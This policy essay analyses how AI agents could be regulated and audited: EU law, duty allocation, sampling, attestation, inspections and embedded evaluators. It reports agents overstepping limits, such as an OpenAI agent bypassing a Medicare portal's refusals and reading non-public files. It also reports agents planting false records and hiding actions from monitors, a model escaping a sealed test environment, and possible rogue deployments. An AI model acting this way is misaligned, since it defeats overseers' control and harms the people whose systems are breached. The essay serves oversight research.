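Singapore's framework is flexible, which suits a technology that changes quickly. IMDA revised it within four months, after more than 60 companies commented. Those comments probably made it more practical, but they also gave firms a say in what the government expects of them. An outsider would struggle to check compliance, because the framework mostly lists things that organisations "should consider". For example, it describes a low rejection rate as something that may be a bad sign, but sets no threshold. A safe practice standard based on the framework would need to add thresholds, required records and deadlines.

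### How well the EU AI Act fits agents

The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this covers most agents. They object that most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and many agents are not high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

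Intended use is an awkward test of risk for an agent that can do many things. An AI office assistant might book travel but also rank job applicants if a manager asks. Recruitment is a high-risk use, but the firm that sold the assistant may never have intended it for that.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that everyone involved has a distinct role. An agent can undermine all three assumptions when it gains a new tool, adapts its plan or recruits a helper from another company. They also find the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to agents. Claude's vending business, for example, could have recorded every sale accurately and still lost money. Enforcement may also be slow, because the Act divides it between national authorities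 and the Commission's AI Office, and an agent can raise questions for both.

Nannini and colleagues take the opposing view in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). They read existing law as already covering agents and set out how providers could comply. The Act's text gives this view considerable support. Its definition includes systems that adapt after release, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to the models inside many agents. The duties to keep logs and suspend a risky system also suit agents well.

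The two views conflict less than they appear to, because a law can cover agents without telling firms what to do about them. Guidance or a technical standard could fill part of that gap, for example by explaining what human oversight means for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day. But guidance cannot make a shopping agent high-risk if the Act does not. Gardhouse and colleagues have the stronger case on agents outside the eight areas, where the Act imposes few duties on the system itself, even if a court reads it broadly.

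### Limits before use, or review afterwards

Reed and colleagues have a more general objection, which is that regulators mostly supervise firms by reviewing what has already happened. They think this will work badly for agents:

1. A reviewer needs to know why an agent failed, but the agent's explanation may be plausible and false.
2. Regulators look for patterns in failures so that other firms can avoid them, but an agent may act differently next time, so one failure reveals little about the next.
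3. The firm then has to correct the agent, and reliable ways to do that are still a subject of research.

They conclude that a firm must have technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as a policy of reviewing its decisions. Reviewers need access to logs while the agent is running, a clear way to report problems and possibly the authority to suspend the agent.

The first and third steps are persuasive, but the second goes too far. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators found that the agents had mostly discussed tasks no model had ever solved, and other developers can use that finding. Reviews are still a good way to learn, although they come too late to help the first victim.

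Live supervision also requires a lot of capacity. If a regulator supervised 1,000 firms, each with an agent like the one in the example, it would have two million actions a day to watch. Reed and colleagues expect AI systems to do most of this work, and a review for the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, has recommended that the FCA develop one. Such a system might detect that a change to one popular model was causing trouble at many firms. But if it used the same model, it might miss the same mistakes as the firms' agents. Close monitoring may also expose a firm to several regulators, since bias in a lending agent could breach financial, data protection and AI law.

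Reed and colleagues suggest judging agents by whether they perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. British law already takes this approach with self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The comparison is familiar to courts, but it can conceal the effect of scale. An employee who takes 50 actions a day and gets 1% wrong makes one mistake every two days. An agent with the same error rate makes 20 mistakes a day if it takes 2,000 actions. A standard based on human performance would therefore also need a limit on the total harm an agent can do before someone has to intervene.

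### Dividing the duties

Shavit and colleagues use an example to show how hard it can be to assign blame. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent.

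A standard can reduce this problem by giving each party duties that do not depend on what the others did. The division of duties below draws on the seven practices and on what each party can control.

| Practice | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable task | Disclose the model's known limits | Test the whole product in realistic conditions | Keep to the tasks it is meant for |
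| Limits and approval | Train the model to respect limits | Enforce permissions and show clear requests | Set spending limits and read requests |
| Defaults | Train the model to ask when unsure | Choose cautious settings | State important preferences |
| Legible activity | Warn where the model's reasoning is unreliable | Keep a log the agent cannot edit | Look at the list of actions |
| Monitoring | Pass on known warning signs | Run the monitor and answer alarms | Report odd behaviour |
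| Attribution | Identify the model version | Issue and register identifiers | Be identifiable when the stakes are high |
| Interruption | Train the model not to resist | Provide a stop that works and test it | Use it when something goes wrong |

The deployer has the most to do because it connects the model to tools and can limit them. A company that both trains a model and sells an agent built on it would have the duties of both developer and deployer. The user's share of responsibility should depend on who the user is. Shavit and colleagues note that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital may reasonably bear more responsibility than a member of the public using a diagnostic app at home. A bank can assign trained staff to review requests, whereas most consumers will approve them on a phone while doing something else.

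Deployers can carry out their duties only if developers tell them about faults. Contracts could require this, but a small deployer has little bargaining power, and developers are likely to resist promises about unpredictable behaviour. One possible solution comes from financial regulation. The FCA requires firms that outsource important work to make sure their suppliers disclose significant problems, cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for agents would give every regulated deployer the same reason to ask for such terms, and a developer that refused would lose those customers.

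In the cheesecake case, the deployer's duties would be the easiest for an inspector to check. The log would show whether the software requested approval before buying an expensive, nonrefundable ticket, and what it displayed to the user.

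## What counts as evidence that a practice is followed

Suppose a standard requires the phone-contract agent to get its user's approval for every payment above £50. If the deployer's records show an approval for each of these payments, the deployer has adopted the practice. The approvals may still prevent very little, because users can tap "yes" without reading. Another deployer might sell an agent that compares prices but cannot pay for anything, so it never asks for approval and its users lose no money.

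The fourth premise, that someone outside the firm can check compliance, concerns adoption. A regulator that wants safer agents also needs to know whether following a practice reduces harm. To test this, a researcher could compare outcomes with and without the practice, for example by putting 200 bad payments into a simulation, sending half to users for approval and letting the other half go straight to the payment software. If 90 of the unreviewed payments went through but only 30 of the reviewed ones, approval stopped about two-thirds of the bad payments that would otherwise have succeeded. Few firms have published such comparisons for agents, so most of the available evidence is about adoption.

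### What firms say about themselves

A signed statement is the easiest evidence to obtain. The regulator sends questions, and an executive signs the answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Statements can cover facts that no outsider can see, and a clearly false statement gives a court definite grounds for a penalty.

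But the person who signs may be mistaken. In May 2026 an Anthropic executive could have signed a statement in good faith that the company's outside testers worked in sealed environments. A model had already reached the internet from one of those environments in April, and nobody noticed for about three months.

A published policy shows what a firm has promised and lets outsiders see when the promise changes, but it is weak evidence of what the firm does. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. In October 2024 Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it. Meta may have become more careful or just written more down. DeepMind replied that the scores left out some of its safety work.

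In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave no company a grade above C+. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. This finding is good evidence about the companies' commitments, but a company with a weaker policy may still test as much as before.

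A document is more informative if an outsider can see the evidence behind it. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it read the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) then reviewed part of the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic drew on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

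METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion from inadequate evidence. A regulator should record those two findings separately, because a firm that relies on inadequate evidence may be wrong next time.

### Sampling the records

Internal records are more direct evidence of what happened, but there are usually too many for an inspector to read. Suppose a standard requires a log of every agent run, and 5% of runs lack one. A random sample of 60 runs would miss the fault with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. This chance is nearly the same whether the firm has ten thousand runs or ten million. Rarer faults require larger samples, because a sample of 60 would miss the fault 55% of the time if only 1% of runs lacked a log. By the 3/n rule, the inspector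 would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

The calculation fails if the firm chooses the sample. Of 100,000 runs, 95,000 have a log, and the firm can hand over 60 of those, even without meaning to deceive. Its product teams may log everything automatically while one research team, with 5% of the runs, logs nothing, and staff may offer the product runs because they seem typical. An inspector who sampled every team would find the problem with a single run from the research team.

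An incomplete list of runs is an even bigger problem. If the firm compiles the list from its logs, the 5,000 unlogged runs are not on it, and every run the inspector picks will have a log, however large the sample. The inspector needs a second source that the firm keeps for another purpose, such as bills for computing time. If a data centre supplied a million chip-hours and the listed runs account for 930,000, someone has to explain the other 70,000. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this compute accounting and acknowledge that it is technically hard to do well. Inspectors could also miss a small unlisted run because the gap it leaves looks like rounding or ordinary waste.

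Records may also be false, like those agents planted in the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

Even a public authority with subpoena power can struggle to obtain records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' cyberattacks. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and no court has tested the allegation. A standard that specified in advance which records a company must produce, and by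 when, would reduce such disputes.

### Staff and whistleblowers

A release checklist may show two signatures for every test, but an engineer might explain in an interview that the second person signs without looking whenever a deadline is close. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several departments so they can compare how the company makes decisions with how its policy describes them.

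Interviewees can mislead an auditor without lying. They may know only how their own team works, or fear for their jobs, and managers may have picked the people most likely to give a good impression. The auditor can reduce these problems by choosing interviewees from the organisation chart and asking several people the same question separately.

Whistleblowers can raise matters that no auditor thought to ask about. For example, David Robinson claims in an essay that a kill switch at OpenAI failed to stop an agent. The essay does not prove this, but an inspector who had read it could request the records of the incident and repeat the shutdown. Testimony is often most useful as a guide to where to look. Silence from staff is much weaker evidence, since people who have seen colleagues dismissed may stay quiet whatever the facts are. Brundage and colleagues propose protected reporting channels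 and, for the most demanding audits, rewards for people who reveal undeclared computing.

### Tests by outsiders and the access they need

An outside tester can find out whether a safeguard works, as well as whether it exists. How much the tester learns depends on access. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests to the system and see its responses. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model itself, including its weights and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two.

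*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than observing a system's outputs for chosen inputs. The phone-contract agent shows why this is plausible. A black-box tester can make a thousand shopping requests and count the bad purchases. With access to the weights, the tester could also retrain a copy slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears, or look for internal signs that the model has recognised the test. Neither kind of access would reveal whether the deployer's staff answer alarms, so the tester also needs company documents and interviews.

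*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box tests. These tests give concrete evidence about the particular system, work whatever its internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access, which could expose a company's secrets. This argument is compatible with the view that black-box tests are insufficient on their own. But the paper goes too far in treating their results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the tester has the version and settings that customers get, and if the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

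Testers do not always get the final version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a weakness in that model's safeguards that OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. A standard could prevent this by requiring the same tester to repeat the failed test on the version that goes on sale.

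A test's result can also depend on how it is scored. When METR (2026) measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's published account. A regulator needs to know both the scoring rule and who could change the published account.

### Inspection on site

An on-site inspector can compare the records with the machines. METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

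They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Hidden actions would be a problem for anyone who samples records, because the firm itself might not know that entries were missing. METR had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in a similar three-week exercise, described in March. Both companies had strong reasons to find these flaws themselves, so outside inspection evidently adds something to internal checks.

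OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. An outsider can therefore conclude that the monitoring had serious flaws in July, but can't tell whether it was sound in October.

Even with more access, an inspector sees only the configuration in place on the day of the visit, and a firm that knows the date can change it beforehand. Unannounced visits would help, and Brundage and colleagues include them in their highest level of assurance. But companies worry that visiting evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and would presumably resist visits they cannot prepare for.

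### Technical attestation

Technical attestation is hardware or cryptographic proof that a stated program ran on stated inputs. In its most common form, it relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor:

1. The inspector reviews a program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The inspector sends the machine a random number, so that it cannot reuse an old answer.
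3. The chip computes the hash of the program it has loaded. It signs this, the random number and a hash of the inputs with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes.

Evaluations can already run on individual machines inside secure enclaves, which are designed to protect both sides' secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

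Tamper-evident logs also work today. Each entry eᵢ is hashed with the previous hash, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so changing entry 500 changes every later hash. If the firm sends the regulator the latest hash each evening (only 32 bytes with a common method), the regulator can detect any later change to that day's entries. The method does not ensure that the original entries were true or that the software logged every event.

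An ordinary attestation covers only the machines in the scheme, so a firm could run something else on other machines. Attesting a whole company is still a research problem. It would require proof that particular data and code produced a particular model, an account of computing use complete enough to rule out a secret training run, and confidence that nobody had tampered with the chips.

Attestation is therefore the strongest evidence of adoption for the machines it covers, but it provides almost no evidence of effectiveness. A chip can prove that the approval software ran before a payment, but not that the user read the request or that the software required approval for the right payments.

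### Four levels of assurance

Auditors usually combine several kinds of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of confidence that a combination can justify. The readiness dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and the last two assume heavy investment.

| Level | What the auditor works with | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
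| 1, limited | A few weeks of black-box tests on one system, with company statements | No sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice may differ from the documents | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with grey-box access, samples of logs and interviews | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
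| 3, high | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Attested hardware, several independent teams, unannounced visits | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

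An auditor at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but is less likely to catch fraud. At level 2, the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The sampling calculation failed because it relied on the same two assumptions. A regulator that suspects a company of hiding runs should not treat a level 2 audit as evidence that it isn't, however thorough the audit was.

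Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one of its products. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's public products in early 2026 could have correctly found every bioweapon filter working and still given a misleading picture of the company, because the filters were off for the contractors' chats.

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, about $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, but a start-up whose agent can make one £50 payment could not justify that expense. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that do such assessments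 and would benefit from more of them, though the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

### Outside reviews in 2026

Outside reviews have since become more ambitious. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought and a wide range of confidential information. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

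This assessment covers more of each company than a level 1 audit, but probably falls short of level 2, because it covered a single month and the companies kept considerable control over the evidence. They had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its use. If a company with a bad result had withdrawn, the public would have seen only the better results. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

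Redaction limited a later review in the same way. METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from August to October, and concluded that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others speed up too. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

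OpenAI has since agreed to further assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Two of the evaluators are METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, which will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

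Few of these reviews are audits in the strict sense, because the reviewers had no public standard to apply. They looked for risks and flaws and used their own judgement about what mattered. Such reviews are valuable for discovering problems, but a regulator cannot use them to determine which companies comply. A safe practice standard would supply the missing criteria.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

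An incident report can provide evidence, without a planned audit, that a practice failed or was missing, but it is useful only if it arrives in time. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on questions about public spending on medicine. When an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The data it saw included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

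The agent got in on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August. It took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, in an email sent on 10 September to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, on 15 September. OpenAI attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

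When a warning comes late, the evidence may already be gone. Suppose a server deletes its access logs after 60 days. The entries for 18 June would disappear on 17 August. A warning on 11 August would have given the agency six days to save them, but one on 10 September would have come 24 days too late. During the delay, any weakness in the portal also stayed open to other intruders, and three other Australian agencies that the agent may have affected had no reason to check their systems. The agent entered the portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so prompt discovery would have given OpenAI another warning that its agents were ignoring refusals.

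A 15-day reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have expired on 26 August, and a 72-hour deadline on 14 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that delay, a standard would need to require monitoring and limit how long records may go unreviewed. OpenAI reasonably wanted to check the facts, since a mistaken report wastes the victim's time, but it could have sent a short warning at once and the details later.

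The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If neither side notices an incident, nobody reports it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

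The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, but a company that looks harder will find more. If one developer monitors all its runs and reports 40 incidents, while another monitors a tenth of its runs and reports six, the second may have had about 60. A fall in reports doesn't necessarily show that a model has improved either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks whether training might suppress the evidence of worse misbehaviour, which could make the model's misbehaviour harder to detect.

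A regulator can estimate how many incidents are missing from a firm's reports if outsiders find some independently. Suppose researchers discover ten incidents, and the firm had already reported six of them. The firm is then reporting roughly 60% of its incidents, so if it has reported 30 in total, the real number is probably around 50. This estimate will be too low if the incidents outsiders can see are also the easiest for the firm to notice, as they may well be.

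### Isolated testing and human approval

The following shows what each kind of evidence could establish about two requirements: that developers isolate dangerous tests, and that people approve an agent's large payments.

| Evidence | Isolated testing | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The developer believes that its tests had no outside connection | The deployer believes that every large payment needed approval |
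| Published policy | Which tests the developer has promised to isolate | Which payments the deployer has promised to send to a person |
| Records | When connection checks ran, and their results | Who approved each payment, and how quickly |
| Staff | Whether people skip checks near a deadline | Whether managers press reviewers to hurry |
| Outside tests | Whether a given model escaped from a given environment | How many planted bad requests reviewers caught |
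| Inspection | Whether the environment matched its record that day | Whether the screen showed the amount and recipient |
| Attestation | That the approved configuration loaded on the covered machines | That the approval software ran on the covered machines |

For isolated testing, a regulator could establish with fair confidence that the required checks ran before the tests on the developer's list. It could not yet rule out an unlisted test, and a record of successful checks does not guarantee that the next model won't find an unknown flaw. Bonta's lawsuit depends partly on this kind of evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws and too little supervision. If a standard had required a connection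 check and a list of shared services before each run, the court could start from those records instead of reconstructing the environment.

Human approval is easier to document and harder to evaluate. The payment system keeps its own record of every transfer, so an inspector can compare that with the approvals and find any payment that lacked one. But neither record shows whether the reviewer was paying attention. Planting bad requests among the real ones provides some evidence of that. If reviewers approve six out of 60 planted requests, the best estimate is that they miss 10%, and the true rate for requests of that sort probably lies between about 4% and 20%. The estimate is too low if reviewers know that a test is under way, or if the planted requests are more obviously wrong than real bad ones. The regulator could reduce both problems by having an outsider choose the test dates and copy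 the requests from payments that customers later disputed.

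## Who does the checking and what happens after a failure

Planting bad requests works better if an outsider picks the dates. But an outsider whom the deployer chooses, pays and can replace next year has a reason to be lenient. The value of outside evidence depends on who gathers it and on what anyone can do when it reveals a failure.

### Four kinds of checker

A government can send its own inspectors to AI developers, as it does to factories, or require each developer to hire an auditor, as companies do for their accounts. It can also license private bodies, usually called independent verification organisations, to check developers against a public standard. A fourth option is to have "embedded evaluators" from an outside organisation work inside a developer for weeks or months, using its systems. They do this under voluntary agreements.

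| Checker | Expertise | Independence | Access | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectorate | Hard to recruit on government pay | Strong towards the firm, weaker towards politicians | Whatever the law grants | Limited by its budget |
| Auditor the firm hires | Can pay market salaries | Weak, because the firm can replace it | Whatever the contract allows | Can grow with demand |
| Licensed verification organisation | Can pay market salaries | Depends on who assigns and pays it, and whether it could lose its licence | Whatever the law makes firms provide | Can grow, if enough bodies qualify |
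| Embedded evaluator | High, but few organisations have it | Depends on the company's continued cooperation | Potentially the deepest | A few people per company |

Licensing keeps a verifier honest only if the verifier could plausibly lose its licence. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and expects to keep each client for five years. If it fails one developer and that client leaves, it loses $10 million. If it wrongly passes the developer and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all five contracts, worth $50 million. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the verifier thinks the chance of losing its licence is above 20%. If the government assigned verifiers to developers, the client could not leave, so a much smaller chance would be enough to keep the verifier honest.

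### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under a new system with four changes:

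- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

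Random assignment of plants makes it likely that the new system caused the difference. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for example, might get a smaller effect.

AI auditors would face the same conflict of interest, and it may be worse. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, while an auditor of frontier models has perhaps five possible clients. Having so few developers would also make random assignment harder. A new team might need months to learn a developer's systems, so frequent changes would waste much of its time.

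Repeat measurements work better for some questions than others. A second team can rerun a connection check or draw another sample of logs, and compare results with the first team. But it has no instrument for measuring whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer, and two honest teams may disagree about that. The Gujarat results therefore apply most directly to checks on whether a developer follows a practice, and less to judgements about whether its model is safe.

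### Random inspections in California

Public inspectors avoid the problem of having clients, but their visits may still achieve nothing. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) tested whether inspections have an effect. They compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected.

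Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or firm survival. They took the injury figures from workers' compensation claims, so the result does not depend on what employers told inspectors. The study also avoids a common problem in research on inspections, where inspected firms look worse because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble.

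But more inspections do not always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes another experiment in Gujarat that increased pollution inspections at randomly chosen plants. Compliance improved only slightly because the regulator was already using its judgement to target the worst polluters, so the extra inspections mostly went to plants where there was less to find.

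With only a handful of AI developers, a regulator could inspect them all and randomly choose the date and department rather than the company. But a flaw in a monitoring system might take weeks to find, whereas an inspector can recognise an unguarded saw at a glance. The benefit would also be hard to measure. If five developers had ten serious incidents a year between them, a 9.4% reduction would mean about one fewer, which could easily be chance. The California study gives good reason to think inspection can reduce harm at a tolerable cost, but its figures shouldn't be used to forecast the results for AI.

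### Boeing and the checkers on its payroll

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a firm's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing staff to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, while Boeing still pays them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In each case, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor.

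Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the system to assess it independently. The House committee that investigated the crashes obtained a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

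Delegation did not create the faulty design, and flying became much safer over the decades that the FAA relied on it. Congress therefore kept the system after the crashes but tightened it in 2020, partly by giving the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees can act on the agency's behalf. The case is better evidence against delegating work the regulator no longer understands than against all delegation.

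This problem could be more serious in AI. The FAA had long experience with aircraft and a large body of technical standards, but an AI regulator might delegate before it had either. OpenAI's process for approving training runs also resembles Boeing's because the people with a veto work for the company. Outside evaluators are not employees, but they can become dependent on the company in other ways.

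### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Apollo Research makes a good argument for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier.

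Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank cannot end an examination just because it dislikes the findings.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks or incidents, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

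Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Although METR could list the important evidence it was unable to discuss, readers still had to trust its judgement on much of it. A report on whether the company had isolated its dangerous tests should need fewer redactions, because its contents would be less useful to competitors.

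OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, with different tasks and terms:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Duration or focus | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
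| METR | Misaligned behaviour and monitoring | First phase covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities only within agreed access and resources |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for an audience of OpenAI's own researchers |

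These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

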